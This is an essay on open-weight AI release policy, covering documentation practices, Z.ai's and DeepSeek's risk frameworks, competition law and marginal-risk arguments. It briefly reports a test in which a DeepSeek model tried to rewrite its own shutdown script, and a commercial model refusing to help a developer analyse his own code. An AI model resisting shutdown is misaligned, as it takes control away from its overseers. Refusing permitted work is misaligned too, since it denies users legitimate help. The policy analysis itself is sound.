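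Academics tried to write the norm into their publication rules. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement on its wider effects on society, and the following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit organisations, issued recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. Both efforts focused on research papers, but companies increasingly released the most capable models as products, which did not need a conference's approval.

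Governments then asked companies for promises. In July 2023 seven American companies told the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks would stop them from releasing a model. The 16 included Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Companies faced no penalty for breaking any of these promises.

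The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but linked to a law. Companies can use the code's safety chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act for the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025). Meta refused to sign the code, but companies that don't sign still have those duties.

### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues recorded which safety measures developers mentioned in the technical reports for 16 models. Ten were among the most popular open-weight language models of 2025, one from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations. The others were image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. The models compare as follows, grouped by where the developer is based.

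| Developer's base | Models | Mention choosing training data for safety | Report tests of a deliberately altered model | Mention staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Europe | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea and Israel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The American developers in the table clearly wrote more about safety, but they may not have done more. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may take a measure without mentioning it, and some of the American reports described later training, not filtering of the original data. All five American models are language models, while all three European ones make images or video, where fewer developers of any nationality report safeguards. The European figures come from only two companies, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. They cover the first version of Stable Diffusion but not the second, from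 which Stability AI says it removed sexual material.

The Seoul promises do not seem to have made much difference to the documentation developers release with their models. Five of the ten language models came from companies that signed in Seoul. The documentation for four of those five mentioned the choice of training data, but so did the documentation for two of the other five. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what a malicious user could turn the model into.

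Filtering the training data is one of the better measures to encourage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it can prevent people from retraining a model for harm ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, one method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. A developer can therefore truthfully report "we filtered the data" even if the filter achieved almost nothing. Developers would also need to report how much data they removed and what the model could still do.

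Model cards show that a documentation norm can spread widely without getting most developers to discuss ethics in any depth. A model card is a short document describing what a model is for and where it fails, and Hugging Face made it the default introduction to every model. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) found that 1,869 of the site's 2,000 most-downloaded models in December 2023 had a card. A keyword search picked out 656 cards that seemed to discuss ethics, but a check of a sample suggested that over a third of these did not. That leaves about 420, or fewer than a quarter of the cards. Many repeated identical wording, and advice on reducing risks was scarce and rarely specific enough to act on.

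### Testing and withholding in 2026

Some developers went further in 2026. Thinking Machines, an American company, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes tests by four outside organisations, which looked at general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and whether the model would deceive its operators. Thinking Machines also studied how dangerous a user could make the model by retraining it. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add much to the risk from open-weight models already available.

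The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting such flaws, against 24.4 for its predecessor. The whole gain came from further training of the same base model, so a company that tested only its new base models would have missed it.

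During the two weeks, approved security firms tried the model under controlled conditions before others got access, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.ai wrote this framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, so it is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Two weeks is also short compared with Google's 90 days, and many organisations take longer than that to install a fix. Still, Z.ai gave a public reason for waiting and gave testers something to do, which makes its release a better example for other developers than GPT-2's.

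The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a model in the green zone with ordinary documentation. A model in the yellow zone needs a restricted or staged release, perhaps to approved researchers first, and a model in the red zone stays unpublished until somebody re-evaluates it. Developers can't restrict a model again after publishing its weights, so the framework advises a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a model on a company's own servers.

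On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that treats online access and downloadable weights as separate decisions, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. The tests will cover the dangers of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. For each danger, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models.

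- A model weaker than the strongest downloadable one (level L1) can go out under standard procedures.
- A model that matches or beats the strongest downloadable one, but not the leading closed ones (L2), needs extra safeguards, and DeepSeek must consider staged release.
- A model that matches the leading closed ones in any area (L3) can go out only if an analysis shows a safe distance from a list of unacceptable outcomes.

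DeepSeek's policy requires an ethics committee of at least seven people to approve open weights at the two higher levels. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that the members come from the company's own departments, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek relies on their judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full analyses. Liu doubts whether such company promises will hold when they conflict with profits. The policy is only days old, so nobody knows whether the committee will refuse a release.

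About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them. This result may have encouraged DeepSeek to publish, though a policy of this length was probably already in preparation. The result also illustrates why DeepSeek tests models without the filters.

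Companies that keep their weights private have also held models back. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model that had fallen short in safety tests, as Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Liu adds that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to have more time for safeguards. These decisions may help make delay respectable. But both companies had plenty of other models to sell, and a company whose reputation rests on a single open model would find it harder to wait.

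### Competition between developers

Chinese developers compete partly by giving models away. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has started to publish the weights of some of its best, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American businesses including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended building up American open models and barring the Chinese ones from federal contract work, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

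The second recommendation shows how hard it would be to establish a norm of delay. An American company that waited three months to publish a model would leave the market to the models that Congress wants to replace. Its Chinese rivals could make the same argument about each other, so each company may fear being the only one to wait.

DeepSeek's levels are a reasonable attempt to measure added risk, but they could make this worse because a model's level depends on what other developers have already published. Suppose DeepSeek has a model at L2, which needs the committee's approval, and a rival then publishes a stronger one without testing it. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval. The least careful developer sets the standard for the others, even though each follows its own policy.

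An open agreement to slow down might solve the problem, but it could be illegal. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers may well lose, since publicly supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing to one. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the open conversations through which norms usually develop.

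Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety. Most experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test methods, which resembles the work of ordinary standards bodies. A joint decision to withhold products would carry much more legal risk, a difficulty the biologists at Asilomar did not face because they were not selling anything.

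### The case for openness

Many developers think that publishing weights is a public service, and a campaign that treats them as reckless deserves to fail. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argued that the benefits of open models outweigh their risks, because researchers can examine the models, businesses can adapt them, and power stays out of the hands of a few companies. They wanted governments to regulate harmful uses, and to hold developers liable for misuse only if they had designed a model to encourage it. They expected openness to help even with much more advanced AI, because more people could work on making it safe.

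Their paper was written when open models performed worse than closed ones. In August 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), though it was worse at exploiting the flaws. The benefits of open models have grown as well. Cornelißen mentions a volunteer software developer whose commercial AI model refused to help analyse a flaw in the developer's own program. Someone with an open-weight model would not have had that problem. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models only a few laboratories would know how to train AI, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern it.

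The argument from marginal risk is the hardest for advocates of delay to answer. It compares the harm expected with a release and the harm expected without it:

marginal risk = harm if the developer publishes − harm if it does not.

If people can already download an equally capable model, the two figures are nearly the same and withholding achieves little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. Cornelißen makes a similar point about GLM-5.3. Even its most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and an attacker who can afford the hardware to run it could instead pay $20 for access to a closed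 model. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company can close a hosted account but can't stop someone who runs the model at home.

The argument is sound for a single release but much weaker for a series. If every developer follows the rule that a new model may be up to 5% more dangerous than the strongest one already published, ten releases that each reach the limit would make the strongest published model 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times as dangerous as at the start. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes this problem and recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A fixed reference point, such as what an untrained person can do with the tools available in a given year, would work better, although it would be harder to measure.

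Openness and caution conflict less for most models than the public debate suggests. The great majority of published models are far from the frontier, and the framework recommends only light measures for them. A campaign that asked every hobbyist to commission outside tests would lose the goodwill of people it needs. *Beyond the Binary* suggests tying release to testable safety criteria, which lets most models through and gives a developer an honest reason to withhold one. Thinking Machines similarly proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, and reconsidering a withheld model when defences improve.

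### What a norm could spread

Documentation is the easiest practice to spread because it takes little work, doesn't stop anyone from publishing, and is easy for anyone to check. Hugging Face could add specific questions to its model card about what the developer filtered, what tests it ran with the safeguards removed, and who else ran them. Anyone considering the model would see if an answer was blank. DeepSeek has promised that its future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, so a campaign could ask DeepSeek's rivals to follow a leading Chinese developer rather than an American regulator.

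Testing before release could spread too, at least among companies. Advocates can truthfully say that more open-weight developers are testing what a malicious user could make of their models, though not that most do. Only one of the 16 models in the 2025 table came with such tests, and Thinking Machines and DeepSeek have since adopted or promised them. Developers also compare themselves with a small group of peers, whose technical reports they read. Businesses that use the models could add pressure. An airline or bank that uses a free Chinese model has no contract to negotiate, but it can refuse to adopt a model that lacks a test report, much as the drug regulator refused products whose makers ignored the NIH guidelines. ChinaTechNews points out that organisations covered by the EU's AI Act may have to test downloaded models themselves before high-risk uses, so a good report from the developer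 would save them money.

Norms can't do much about the quality of the tests. A company that tests its own models can choose easy tests, and outside testers who depend on the company for access and payment may hesitate to criticise it. Governments could require independent testing for the most capable models and protect researchers who publish unwelcome results.

Short release delays might become common if developers give them a purpose and an end date. A developer could announce a model's unusual abilities, give approved defenders access for a fixed number of weeks, and then publish the weights along with what it had learned. Each company could adopt such a policy on its own, which is safer under competition law than agreeing on one with rivals. The delay would have to be short enough to keep customers from leaving. If a developer copied the software industry's 90-day wait, its competitors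 probably wouldn't wait as long.

Keeping a model permanently unreleased requires legal rules, because a single developer who ignores the norm can do the damage by releasing one. That developer may be the one that cares least about its reputation, or one whose government wants the model published. A law can at least bind every developer in a country, and it spares careful companies from choosing between their principles and their customers. Rules in both the United States and China would be much better, because a ban in one country could move the release to another.

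Legislators should limit such a rule to the few models that reach a stated danger level, and should set that level themselves after consulting scientists. Otherwise the decision stays with company committees, which are best placed to understand a model but have the most to gain from releasing it.
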